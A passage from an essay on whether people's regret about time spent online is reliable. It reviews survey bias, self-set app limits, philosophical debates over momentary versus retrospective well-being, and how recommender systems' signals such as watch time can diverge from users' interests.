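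Researchers can measure this bias directly when they have records to compare with people's answers. In a study of Ugandan firms that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 85% of tax evaders denied it. But there is no record of how much someone really regrets an evening online, and figures for tax evasion can't substitute for one, so researchers can only change the conditions under which people answer and see whether the answers change. No published study seems to have done this for regret over time online, so the size and even the direction of the bias are unknown.

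### People who like to look good

A social desirability scale asks about admirable habits that hardly anyone keeps all the time. People who claim many of them are presumably inclined to present themselves well. If people express regret partly to look respectable, high scorers should report more of it than low scorers whose time online was similar.

Research on problematic phone and internet use suggests that people who want to look respectable report fewer problems, not more. *Duration, frequency, and time distortion* (Marciano and Camerini, 2022) studied 84 Swiss adolescents whose phones logged their use. The adolescents also rated statements such as "Using my smartphone longer than I had intended". After the researchers controlled for gender, logged use and other factors, those more inclined to give socially desirable answers reported fewer problems (a standardised coefficient of −0.455).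 *The Impact of Mental Health Predictors of Internet Addiction among Pre-Service Teachers* (Essel, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2022) found a weaker link in the same direction (a correlation of −0.21) in an anonymous online survey of 405 trainee teachers in Ghana. Both teams conclude that people understate their problems.

Both results are doubtful. Marciano and Camerini's table of simple correlations shows a positive correlation of 0.478, which contradicts their regression and their description of the result. Essel and colleagues report that more depressed trainees had far lower addiction scores (−0.72), which is so unlike other research that it raises doubts about how they scored their scales. High scorers may also be telling the truth, since someone with unusually good habits may be good at putting her phone away.

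Even if people hide problems, they may not hide regret. Saying "I can't put my phone down" admits a weakness, while saying "I regret last night" also condemns it, which may sound better than admitting nothing. Researchers would therefore need to compare scores on a social desirability scale with regret itself. Ahmed and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on addiction, depression, loneliness and self-control, but list no measure of social desirability.

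If people expressed regret as a stock answer, it should also vary little from one session to another. But Guo and colleagues found that people most regretted sessions without a specific goal, and that on social media they regretted viewing algorithmic content and comment threads more than talking to people or searching for information. This counts against a stock answer. People may still overstate their regret selectively, because someone who wants to look responsible would be most careful to express regret about aimless scrolling.

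### Changing who hears the answer

Another test is to have an interviewer ask a random half of a sample about wasted time, while the other half answers on an anonymous web form. If people report more waste to the interviewer, they are probably exaggerating some of their regret, and if they report less, they are probably hiding it.

Surveys on other subjects have used this design. In an experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Methods can matter* (2015), two random groups of Americans answered the same 60 questions on many topics, one group by telephone and the other on the web. Their answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. A Norwegian experiment cited by Bursztyn and colleagues checked answers against voting records. It found that 4.2% of people falsely claimed to have voted when they spoke to an interviewer, compared with 2.8% on the web.

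Participants in the studies by Ahmed and Guo rated their regret on a screen, which should have reduced the pressure to impress. The researchers could still connect each rating to a person's phone use, so the ratings were not fully anonymous. The most vivid statements of guilt, such as those of the students in Türkiye, come from interviews, where the pressure is likely to be greater.

Television viewers may give respectable answers too. Steiner (1963) reported a national survey of American viewers in *The People Look at Television*. According to Time's *Television the Mass Tasteland*, 23% of viewers with postgraduate education said they liked information and public affairs programmes best, compared with 5% of those with only a grade school education. Steiner compared educated viewers' answers with records of what they watched and concluded that the two were very different.

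However, a mismatch with the records doesn't prove that people were trying to impress. In *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, Prior used experiments within two representative surveys to find out why people overstate how much television news they watch. Prior found that they did so because the questions demanded too much of their memory, not because of social desirability. Steiner's viewers may also have sincerely preferred serious programmes but been too tired to watch them in the evening.

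A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. One random group sees three harmless statements, such as "I cooked a meal yesterday", and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same three plus "I wasted time online yesterday". If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, the difference of 0.5 means about 50% of people think they wasted time. If 60% of a third group say so when asked directly, the extra 10 percentage points could be people claiming regret because it sounds respectable.

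The method needs large samples. With 500 people in each list group and counts that typically vary by 0.8, the margin of error on that 50% is about 10 points either way, so even this gap could be due to chance. Some people also get confused by the lists. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18% of the firms that the list method identified as evaders were compliant, compared with 5% for direct questions. A similar mistake about wasted time would raise the list estimate and could hide an overstatement. The nearest use of the method to screen time may be a variant in *Item Sum Double-List Technique* (Krumpal, Jann and colleagues, 2018), which was tried in an online survey about sexual partners and pornography consumption. It measures how much people consume, not whether they regret it.

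### Balanced and one-sided questions

Many questions about regret present only one side. "I feel regret about this phone use session" encourages people to agree, and some people agree with almost any statement. A balanced question would mention both possibilities: "Some people feel their time online yesterday was well spent, and others feel it was wasted. Which is closer to your view?" If researchers randomly give each version to half of a sample and reported regret is higher with the one-sided wording, that wording has inflated it. The comparison would not show why, since people may agree out of politeness, laziness or a wish to look responsible.

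*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) asked American adults a balanced question about their smartphone use, which began by saying that some people feel they use their phones too much, while others are happy with their use or would like to use them more. Of those who answered, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, 0.5% said too little, and the rest, more than half, said too much. Those who said too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. One-sided wording therefore can't be the only reason people complain about their phones, but nobody in the study received a one-sided version, so it doesn't show how much such wording increases complaints.

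Most of the same people said that their smartphones made their lives better, and only 19% said worse. On average, the group wanted to use Facebook 22% less, leave email and maps unchanged, and spend slightly more time on music and podcasts. Someone who was only trying to sound responsible might have been harsher about phones in general.

Even a balanced question can influence people. Telling them that others use their phones too much makes it easier to admit doing the same, but it may also suggest that this is the expected answer. Studies of such "forgiving" wording have had mixed results. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues review, a forgiving introduction had no overall effect on how much sexual media content people said they consumed, but people who scored high on a social desirability scale reported more of it.

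### Limits that people set for themselves

People who only pretend to regret their time online should be reluctant to give anything up to reduce it. Allcott and colleagues tested this over 12 weeks in 2020. They recruited about 2,000 people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, and installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen 60% could also use the app to set daily time limits on any other app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise the current day's limit. Depending on their group, people who reached a limit could get more time immediately, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

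Although the researchers encouraged people to set limits but did not pay them to, 89% set limits below their previous use at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Time on the six main targets (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers) fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with people who had no access to limits. In the final week, about six weeks after the last survey, the reduction was still 19 minutes.

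The experiment also measured how much people valued the limits in dollars. People made a series of choices between keeping the feature for three more weeks and giving it up for a payment, with payments ranging from $20 down to −$1. On average, they would forgo $4.20 to keep it. About 58% would forgo some money, and 20% would forgo more than $10.

People's complaints also changed with their behaviour. Another random group could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Afterwards, the further reduction they said they wanted was about 9 percentage points smaller than among people without the payment, whereas a stock complaint about phones would have stayed the same.

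These choices concern future use, so they don't directly show that people thought their past evenings were wasted. About 12 of the 22 minutes saved by the limits went to other apps on the same phone, so the participants seem to have objected to particular apps more than to screen time in general.

### Could the limits be for show too?

People may also set limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that Carrera and others found that this, or simple mistakes, could explain why people accept commitment devices like these. They give three reasons why these explanations are less likely here. First, people kept their limits for weeks. Second, a separate calculation, based on how much people valued the payment for using their phones less, suggested even larger problems of self-control. Third, people who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of such problems.

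The third reason is weak, because someone who wants to look responsible could set strict limits and give matching answers in the surveys. The valuation of the limits is also a less demanding test than it sounds. The researchers carried out the price-list choices of only 0.2% of participants, so a person who placed no value on the limits would have lost less than one cent on average (0.002 × $4.20) by pretending they were worth $4.20. Participants may not have known how low the odds were, since the instructions for a similar choice said only that the computer had selected "some participants".

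The weeks of reduced use are much better evidence. A person who set limits only for show would have had to put up with daily interruptions to her Facebook use long after the last survey. But she knew the app was still recording her use, and the researchers had walked her through setting limits that matched her stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

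Another part of the experiment provides a limited check on whether people shade their answers to look disciplined. Participants predicted their future use and were randomly assigned a reward of either $1 or $5 for a sufficiently accurate prediction. Those without limits or payments for cutting down underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day. If they had deliberately predicted too little use, the larger reward should have raised their predictions. The average prediction was practically the same with either reward, so they were probably too optimistic rather than insincere, although an extra $4 is a modest incentive.

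A stricter test would offer the limits through a company with no visible link to the study, some weeks after people rated their regret, and carry out every purchase. If people who reported strong regret were no more willing to pay than others, that would suggest they had overstated it. They might still be sincere if they thought the limits wouldn't work or that they could manage without them. Some people already limit their phone use without a researcher suggesting it. About 5% of those who completed the first survey said they used another app to do this, and Allcott and colleagues excluded them from the experiment.

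### Where heavy use is normal

The respectable answer depends on who is listening. Among friends who spend the next day quoting last night's clips, the student may sound superior if she calls the clips a waste of time. In the formula, her true regret is still 3, but the acceptable answer may now be 1. With the same k of 0.25, she will report 2.5 to her friends and 3.5 to a tutor who expects a 5. A survey of equal numbers of students in each situation would produce an average of 3, which is correct only because the two errors cancel out.

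People may also use a service they dislike because their friends use it. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment in which many American college students chose to use platforms they wished did not exist. If such a student keeps paying for access because her friends are there, her willingness to pay is poor evidence that her complaints about the platform are insincere.

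To find out whether students are under pressure to exaggerate regret or to hide it, researchers could ask them how many of their friends would say that an evening of clips was wasted, and how many would truly think so. Bursztyn and colleagues have used this pair of questions on political topics, giving each question to a different group. If students expect more friends to say it than to think it, they see a pressure to exaggerate regret; if they expect the reverse, they see a pressure to hide it. Researchers could then tell a random half of the students that their friends will read their answers, and the other half that a tutor will, and see whether reported regret moves in the direction the students expect.

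## Should the moment or the later judgment count as the person's interest?

Even if the student remembered her evening accurately, had no prejudice against screens and answered every question honestly, she could still say both that she enjoyed the clips and that she should have gone to bed. Better research methods won't show whether her enjoyment or her later judgment should count as her interest. That depends on what makes time good for the person who spends it, which is a philosophical question about well-being.

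### The case for the moment

Someone who thinks that the moment should count can argue from three premises:

1. What an episode adds to a person's good is how it feels.
2. Feelings add up over time, and every minute counts equally.
3. When people look back, they add their feelings up wrongly.

If all three are true, the sum of momentary ratings measures the person's interest, and a later judgment that conflicts with it is mistaken.

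Kahneman and colleagues defend the second and third premises in their 1997 paper but adopt the first only for some situations. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) went further and proposed assessing a person's happiness over a period from a dense record of momentary ratings. The person still gives the ratings herself, but the rule for adding them up is objective because it doesn't rely on her memory. In *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, Alexandrova (2005) reports that Kahneman wrote in the 1999 work that people "do not generally know how happy they are", and that policy should aim to raise his measure instead of reported satisfaction.

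An invented patient in the 1997 paper has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Because he never remembers the shock, he is equally willing to use either toaster the next morning. The mornings with a shock are still plainly worse for him, so feeling might matter on its own, even when it affects neither memory nor choice. The same reasoning should apply to pleasure that nobody remembers.

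Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, apply the same reasoning to a music lover who listens to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end. People often say that the noise from such a scratch ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis reply that it ruined only the memory, because it couldn't undo half an hour of pleasure.

People can also remember an experience as better than it was. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts don't regret their addiction partly because of duration neglect, which leads them to remember the intense pleasure and disregard how much longer the milder suffering lasted. Someone who remembers one wonderful video and forgets the two dull hours she spent looking for it would make the same mistake.

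Counting moments includes the moments spent offline. The 1997 paper gives every moment equal weight, whenever it occurs, partly to avoid a bias towards acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms. The student's tired morning therefore counts as much as her evening. Someone who defends counting moments can agree that she should have gone to bed, as long as the reason is how she felt the next day.

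### Do feelings add up?

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, objects that the order of experiences matters. John rates a football match 6 and the beer he drinks afterward 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it 5 and the match −3, because he has to run on a full stomach, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that order stops mattering only when two experiences are far enough apart not to affect each other.

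This example doesn't refute the second premise. As Kahneman and Riis explain, the premise claims only that the order of the feelings themselves makes no difference. Changing the order of events changed John's feelings, and adding up those feelings gives a sensible answer in both cases. A counterexample would need two sequences that contain the same feelings in a different order and differ in value.

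*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares two lives. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Each moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the total momentary well-being is the same. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. Even someone who disagrees can see that this preference is reasonable, but it would have no basis if well-being over a life were simply that total.

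Kahneman and Riis don't share the intuition. They imagine a 60-year-old woman about whom we know only that her happiness differed greatly between her thirties and her forties, and they see no reason why the order should affect how good her life was. Velleman would partly agree. He thinks that a politician who could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties would probably not care which, if he knew nothing else about his life. But the politician would care whether the success rewarded a long struggle or came just before a decline. So Velleman and Kahneman and Riis disagree mainly about whether the meaning of events adds anything to a person's good beyond the feelings those events produce, and less about order.

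Velleman compares two lives that each include ten unhappy years of marriage. In one, the couple divorces and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the person becomes happy with the same partner. The two lives may feel the same day by day, but the bad years were the foundation of the good ones only in the second. Later events can thus change what a period contributed to someone's life without changing how it felt.

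The same could happen with time online. If the student becomes a film editor and traces her interest in editing to those clips, the evening will have been less of a waste than she thought at eight the next morning. Changing her mind for this reason would not be a bias, because she would be considering something that hadn't happened when she first judged the evening.

Someone who defends adding up moments could reply that such meaning is part of the value of individual moments. *A new well-being atomism* proposes that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments, but that momentary value can include features that simpler theories leave out. Adding up moments might then still be the right method, but if a moment's value depends on more than how it feels, asking people how they feel won't measure it.

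Velleman's argument also has limited force for a single evening. He allows that a life with almost no story, spent inactive and half conscious, would be worth exactly the sum of its moments. An evening of unrelated clips doesn't have much of a story either. A thousand such evenings may be different, because they could keep someone from writing the novel she had planned.

Velleman argues that people live from one moment to the next as well as across a lifetime, so what is good for someone at a particular moment counts in its own right. He therefore does not conclude that the whole life should always take precedence. Schechtman (2022) observes that many people assume living well means subordinating either the present or the whole life to the other, and that Velleman rejects this assumption. If he is right, the student's pleasure at eleven and her regret at eight can conflict without either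 being a mistake.

Mitrouchev also questions whether every minute should count equally. A man might give extra weight to his evening because he cares more about feeling good when he plays with his cat than about feeling bad when he gets up for work. Mitrouchev contrasts this with an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined someone who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less. Similarly, the student has no reason to discount her tiredness just because it will come tomorrow. The man may have a reason to favor the evening if he values the time with his cat for more than the pleasure it gives him, but then he is disputing the first premise, that only feeling counts.

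### Is feeling all that matters?

Alexandrova's examples challenge that premise. In one, someone is delighted to hear that a rival has failed, but later feels ashamed and decides that her delight wasn't real happiness. Kahneman could answer that shame is unpleasant, so it will lower her total when she feels it. Alexandrova thinks this misses the point, because the person is not only reporting that she feels bad now but also refusing to count the earlier pleasure in her favour at all.

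Someone might spend an hour joining in the mockery of a stranger online, rate every minute 4 out of 5, and later be appalled that she enjoyed it. This example shows that a person can reasonably deny that a particular pleasure was good for her. It doesn't show that momentary ratings measure pleasure badly, since Alexandrova accepts that nobody can change afterwards how an experience felt. Conversely, a mountaineer may look back on a long, gruelling expedition and judge that life doesn't get any better, whatever ratings she gave on the way up.

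In another of Alexandrova's examples, borrowed from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, she may decide that she had been happy but that her life had not been going well. A man who has enjoyed months of messages from an online admirer faces the same decision when he learns that the admirer is a swindler. No rating he gave during those months could have reflected the fraud.

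Some people would insist that the woman was well off until she learned the truth, and Alexandrova acknowledges that intuitions differ. She claims only that the woman should be able to revise her verdict. Researchers usually rely on people's own reports because they regard each person as the best judge of her own well-being, so it would be odd for them to give every minute equal weight when the person herself would not.

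These examples show that pleasure may not be enough, but they don't establish that a person's overall judgment of their life is the right standard. In *What is this thing called Happiness?* (2010), the philosopher Fred Feldman rejects both the theory that happiness is pleasant sensation and the theory that it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. He also argues that some psychological research doesn't measure happiness.

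### What errors of memory prove

Good evidence supports the third premise where length is concerned, but for ordinary browsing the errors seem small and mostly make the time seem better than it was. The premise also discredits a later judgment only if the person was trying to add up her feelings, and someone who calls an evening wasted is also judging what else she could have done with it.

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial seem to have made a mistake because only feeling was at stake and they added it up wrongly. Alexandrova agrees that momentary ratings may be the correct measure for a painful medical procedure, but she thinks that a court, for example, should care more about fairness than about how the participants feel. People have to decide which kind of situation they are in, and that is partly a moral decision. An evening online usually involves more than feeling,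 so it is harder to judge than the cold-water trial.

Researchers may also be able to correct for neglect of duration while still relying on memory. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers would give an estimate of the total experience that accounts for duration, although a mistake in either answer would affect the estimate.

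### How Kahneman changed his mind

In a later chapter, Kahneman and Riis explicitly withdraw Kahneman's 1999 claim that people's evaluations of their lives are just flawed measures of how their lives feel. They recommend measuring experience and evaluation separately, because evaluations influence decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives.

How people feel in the moment can differ from how they later judge their lives. Kahneman and Riis describe a study of 1,018 working women in Texas in which income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment over a day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, but reported slightly better moods. Kahneman and Riis don't give a general answer about which of the two counts as well-being when they differ.

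In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman went further and said that people "don't want to be happy" in the sense of feeling good from moment to moment, but want to be satisfied with their lives. In a public conversation in 2022, he said that he no longer saw momentary happiness as the whole solution but had not replaced it with life satisfaction, and that the problem had left him baffled. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan replied that people don't all want the same thing. Of a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, about 60% said they would choose high life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness, and 40% said the opposite.

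Kahneman changed his mind because of what people want, but people can want things that aren't good for them. Kahneman and Riis cite a study of holidays in which remembered enjoyment predicted whether people wanted to repeat the trip, while the enjoyment they reported during it did not. This shows that people choose by what they remember, but not that they should. Still, a theory of a person's good needs a strong justification for disregarding what she wants for herself, and people's errors in adding up their feelings don't provide one.

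### The case for the later judgment

When the student looks back, she can consider what the evening led to, what it kept her from doing, whether it served her goals, and whether it meant anything to her. A rating of how she feels at eleven at night leaves most of this out. The later judgment is also her own view, formed when no clip is distracting her.

The later judgment lets the student decide how much each part of her life should count. Alexandrova describes a man who spends equal time gardening and being with his family, and enjoys both equally, but values his family more. A sum of his feelings treats the two as equal, and he may reasonably object to that. Similarly, the student might give more weight to an hour of messaging an old friend than to an equally pleasant hour of watching clips.

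But a later judgment is also biased, even when memory is perfect. By eight in the morning, the student has already had the pleasure, and only the drawbacks are left. She would naturally prefer to have written the essay last night, much as she would prefer that her flatmate had done the washing-up. She would have had to do the work at eleven o'clock, but any reluctance she felt then no longer affects her judgment.

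One way to check for this bias is to ask the student in the morning to plan the coming evening, while its pleasure is still ahead of her. If she chooses the essay again, her regret probably reflects what she values. If she plans another evening of clips, her regret may only be a wish that somebody else had written the essay. The check isn't perfect, because it's easy in the morning to plan to work that night.

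### Which later self?

The student's judgment may depend on when she looks back. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that as time passes, people increasingly regret having chosen work or restraint over pleasure. Hyperopia, or long-sightedness, here means giving up too much enjoyment for the sake of the future.

In a working version of the article, Keinan and Kivetz describe scenarios in which one person gives in to a temptation and another resists it. Participants judged which of the two felt more regret. In one test, 124 university students considered a choice between chocolate cake and fruit salad made one day, one year or five years earlier. In two smaller tests at a train station, 48 travellers considered a choice between a cheap and an expensive cruise, and 44 considered one between working and going to a celebration, made either the day before or twenty years earlier.

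The researchers also asked college students about their own winter breaks. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), the students thought they had spent too much of their recent break relaxing and too much of the previous year's break studying and working. Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake* adds that the researchers asked alumni similar questions about a winter break 40 years earlier, and that the pattern depended on how long ago the break had been.

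Kivetz and Keinan attribute the reversal to two emotions that change at different rates. Guilt about indulging is strong at first but soon fades, while the feeling of having missed out lasts and can grow. In the working version, they suggest this happens because turning down one party seems harmless when there will be others. People can see only years later how many they turned down, and that some of those chances never came again.

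These comparisons all point in the same direction, but none follows one person's regret about one decision over the years. The scenarios show what people expect others to regret, which may differ from what others actually regret. The students were judging two different winter breaks, and they may have studied harder during one of them. Alumni are looking back further than students, but they are also older and went to college at a different time.

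Even if the pattern is real, a judgment made decades later isn't necessarily better than an earlier one. After 40 years, a graduate has her degree regardless of how she spent one winter break, so she can easily wish she had studied less. She has a wider view of her life but may have forgotten what was at stake. A judgment made the next morning can err in the opposite direction, because the essay is urgent and one lost evening can seem more important than it is.

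It is also unclear how people will eventually judge an evening spent watching clips. The pleasures in these studies included parties, celebrations and cruises, which people may expect to remember, but the Facebook users in Bath soon forgot most of the posts they saw. At sixty, the student may wish she had gone out more, and may blame her evenings on Instagram as much as her evenings in the library. The finding that regret about pleasure fades is therefore a poor reason to expect regret about scrolling to fade.

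Thinking about a particular later self can also change what people do now. *Remedying Hyperopia*, by Keinan and Kivetz, reports two field experiments, one at a shopping mall and one around Thanksgiving. They showed that people who thought about what they would regret in the long run bought more pleasurable products and fewer practical necessities, and spent more on shopping. A shop therefore has an interest in asking customers what they will regret in twenty years, while a seller of study guides would do better to ask what they will regret tomorrow morning, even though both would be appealing to the customer's own later judgment.

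### What an informed person would endorse

If no single moment of looking back has special authority, perhaps a judgment's authority depends on how well informed it is. On a third view, the student's interest is what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and were free of the known distortions. She would know how the evening felt throughout, how long it lasted, what she could really have done instead and how the next day went. She wouldn't give the last clip extra weight because it came last, or condemn the evening to impress her tutor. Her momentary ratings and her regret would both be useful but inconclusive evidence of what she would conclude with that knowledge and without those distortions.

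Alexandrova discusses a related case, in which women raised to believe that education is unnecessary or even harmful for them reflect on their lives and find nothing wrong. Some philosophers would say their satisfaction isn't authentic, because they would change their minds if they had a proper opportunity. Alexandrova doesn't want to make the conditions for reflection too demanding, but she thinks any measure of well-being should at least let the women revise their verdicts when they learn more.

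She also suggests a practical method, in which an interviewer goes through the record of a person's momentary feelings with them and invites them to revise the total in light of their moral or other aspirations. In the student's case, the record could include her ratings of the clips, the time she spent, her sleep and what happened to the essay.

However, such an interview can only approximate the informed verdict. Nobody has all the relevant facts, and how someone presents them can affect the answer. Seeing a line on a graph won't make the student laugh again, but she may still feel tired during the interview. There may not even be a single informed verdict, because given the same facts, she might put rest first on one day and achievement first on another.

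Another objection is that the view invites paternalism. Because the informed verdict is hypothetical, other people can claim to know it better than the person herself. A company could dismiss a user's regret as guilt she would get over on reflection, and a parent or regulator could dismiss her enjoyment as a compulsion she would want to be rid of. When someone has reflected on her own well-being and stands by the result, Alexandrova asks, "who is any outsider to gainsay that?"

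Two restrictions would reduce the danger. Outsiders should correct an error only if they can demonstrate it without assuming what the verdict ought to be, as with a wrong estimate of the hours, and only if the person herself would recognise it as an error. They should also accept that knowing what is good for someone doesn't by itself entitle them to impose it, since an adult may be free to spend an evening badly. Under these restrictions many cases will remain undecided, because nobody will have enough evidence to overrule what the person said at the time or what she says now.

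### Four cases

The three views agree more often than a reader would expect from the arguments between them. The table shows the judgment each view most likely implies for four kinds of time online.

| Case | How it felt | Later judgment | Informed endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant evening, soon forgotten | Good | Good at first, perhaps "nothing to show for it" later | Probably good |
| A dull hour with one important message | Bad, unless later feelings count | Worthwhile | The message was worthwhile, but most of the hour wasn't |
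| Guilt from a norm the person rejects | Good, minus the discomfort of the guilt | Depends on whether guilt counts as a judgment | Good |
| Compulsive scrolling without enjoyment | Bad | Bad | Bad, unless the alternative was worse |

A man watches funny clips for two hours, with nothing better to do and no loss of sleep. A month later he remembers none of them and wonders what the point was. But forgetting is normal. Kahneman and Riis estimate that a waking day contains about 20,000 psychological moments, nearly all of which disappear. If time were worthless whenever people forgot it, most of everyone's life would be worthless, including most meals and conversations. He may still wish he had done something memorable, which would make the evening second best, but not a waste on any view that gives some weight to how life feels.

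A woman spends an hour on a dull feed and rates every minute −1, except the one when she reads a message from a brother she hasn't spoken to for years, which she rates +5. Her ratings add up to −59 + 5 = −54, so by the sum of its moments it was a bad hour. But if she and her brother make up, the following months may contain enough good moments to outweigh it many times over. Kahneman and Riis treat a college graduation the same way. The moment itself gets no extra weight, but it affects how people feel long before and after it.

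Velleman could add that the message changed the meaning of the quarrel, which might now be something the two of them overcame. Either way, she has good reason to be glad that she read it. But if the message would have reached her anyway, the other 59 minutes added nothing. She would do better to judge the message and the scrolling separately, because if she rated the hour as a whole, she would credit the feed for what her brother wrote.

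A woman grew up in a family that considered all idleness sinful. She has thought carefully about this belief and no longer holds it, but she still feels guilty after a restful hour of videos. If she rates the hour +3 throughout and the guilt −2 for 20 minutes, her total is (3 × 60) − (2 × 20) = 140 rating-minutes. The guilt counts as an unpleasant feeling, but that doesn't make it a correct judgment of the hour.

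In this case, anyone who gives priority to the later judgment has to choose between what the person feels and what she thinks. Her considered view is that the hour was fine, so that view is the better candidate for her judgment. Kahneman and Riis reach a similar conclusion about whole countries. They argue that if French culture makes people more negative about their lives without making those lives feel any worse, experience is the better guide to well-being.

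The norm may also have lowered her momentary ratings, as the articles about wasteful leisure lowered ratings of the cat videos. But people can easily reject a norm when it is inconvenient. If she thinks idleness is harmless while she is watching but agrees with her family again by morning, her guilt may express something she does believe.

People who keep scrolling although they don't enjoy it feel bad at the time, regret it afterwards and would probably not endorse it if they were better informed. The three views therefore agree, but the case exposes a problem in how researchers define a good moment. Alexandrova notes that Kahneman defined momentary utility as the strength of a person's disposition to continue an activity, but measured it by asking people how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. The two can differ, since someone may want to escape the effect of a drug even though it is pleasant,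 and a compulsive scroller may carry on with a feed they find unpleasant.

Kahneman and Riis propose asking people whether they feel impatient for their current situation to end. That would help because someone can keep scrolling while wanting to stop, and asking would reveal a wish that her behaviour does not show.

The conclusion changes if scrolling prevents something worse. A man who lies awake at three in the morning may rate his feed at −1 and the panic he feels without it at −4. Each minute of scrolling is then three points better than a minute of panic, and if he had no other way to calm down, he would be right to prefer it. He could endorse scrolling that night and still want treatment for the panic, so that he has a better option next time.

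## What does a recommender system learn from each signal?

Even a company that sincerely wanted to give people time they wouldn't later call wasted would have to rely on what its software can record. It has enormous amounts of data on watch time, clicks and likes. It also knows who came back the next day, and it can survey a small share of its users. These signals reflect different evaluations of the same evening, so a system trained on one may serve the student well by that standard and badly by another.

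### How more use can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach.

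The model splits a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. She views items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive part, and she views the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The forward-looking part gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. For every item she views, she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. Once she has had enough, further items bring her no value, but she can leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive part.

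These assumptions give the expected number of items she views (T) and their expected net value to her (S):

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If S would be negative, the forward-looking part foresees this and she doesn't open the app.

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten items on average. The results then depend on p:

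| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column. As it makes its content more moreish, the user's use rises steadily, then drops to zero when she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness (p) changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

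Longer sessions can also result from better content. If it raises q to 0.95 and p is zero, she views 20 items and gains 40. If q stays at 0.9 and p rises to about 0.91, she also views 20 items but gains only 10. The platform can't distinguish these cases from session length alone.

Moreishness is not always bad, because catchy videos are often better ones. If an item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 3 + p, the user does best when p is about 0.68. She then views 12 items and gains almost 25, compared with 20 when no items are moreish. But her sessions are longest when p is about 0.97, where she views 40 items and gains nothing. A platform that removed everything catchy would therefore also serve her poorly, though less so than one that maximized session length.

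Sessions can also grow because content takes longer to give people what they came for, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a single short video. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the longest sessions are not the most valuable ones, the content that produces them must be more moreish or padded in this way. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising use is close to the best policy for users.

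Some recent evidence suggests that people can watch many extra items. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Renjie Bao of Princeton University about an American platform for short dramas with one-minute episodes. Bao inferred how much people planned to watch from how much credit they bought, and found that paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended. This method avoids a weakness of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, in which people reported both their intentions and their regret after the session. But the estimate depends on Bao's model of why people buy credit, and viewers who pay to follow a serial may find it harder to stop than people watching unrelated clips.

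The model by Kleinberg and colleagues also rests on a disputed assumption about what counts as a person's interest. It treats the preferences of the student's forward-looking part as her real ones and gives the extra items no value, even if she laughs at every one. If each extra item gives her pleasure worth 0.8 and that pleasure counts, an extra item lowers her net value by only 0.2, and at a p of 0.9 her net value is 18.2 instead of 11. The model shows how use and value can diverge, but it can't show how far they diverge for the student until somebody decides whether her pleasure in the extra items counts.

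### The same two sessions under different signals

Sessions A and B show how the choice of signal changes what a system would recommend. In A, the woman watched videos for 45 minutes and then found a nasty comment. In B, she chatted with friends for 20 minutes.

| Signal | Session A | Session B | Would promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | A |
| Total enjoyment | 170 | 70 | A |
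| Peak-end score | 1 | 5 | B |
| Enjoyment over the full 50 minutes, if her free time is worth 5 | 170 | 220 | B |
| The same, if her free time is worth 0 | 170 | 70 | A |

A ranks higher on both watch time and total enjoyment here, but only because she liked the videos. If she had rated them −1 and kept watching, A would still rank higher on watch time.

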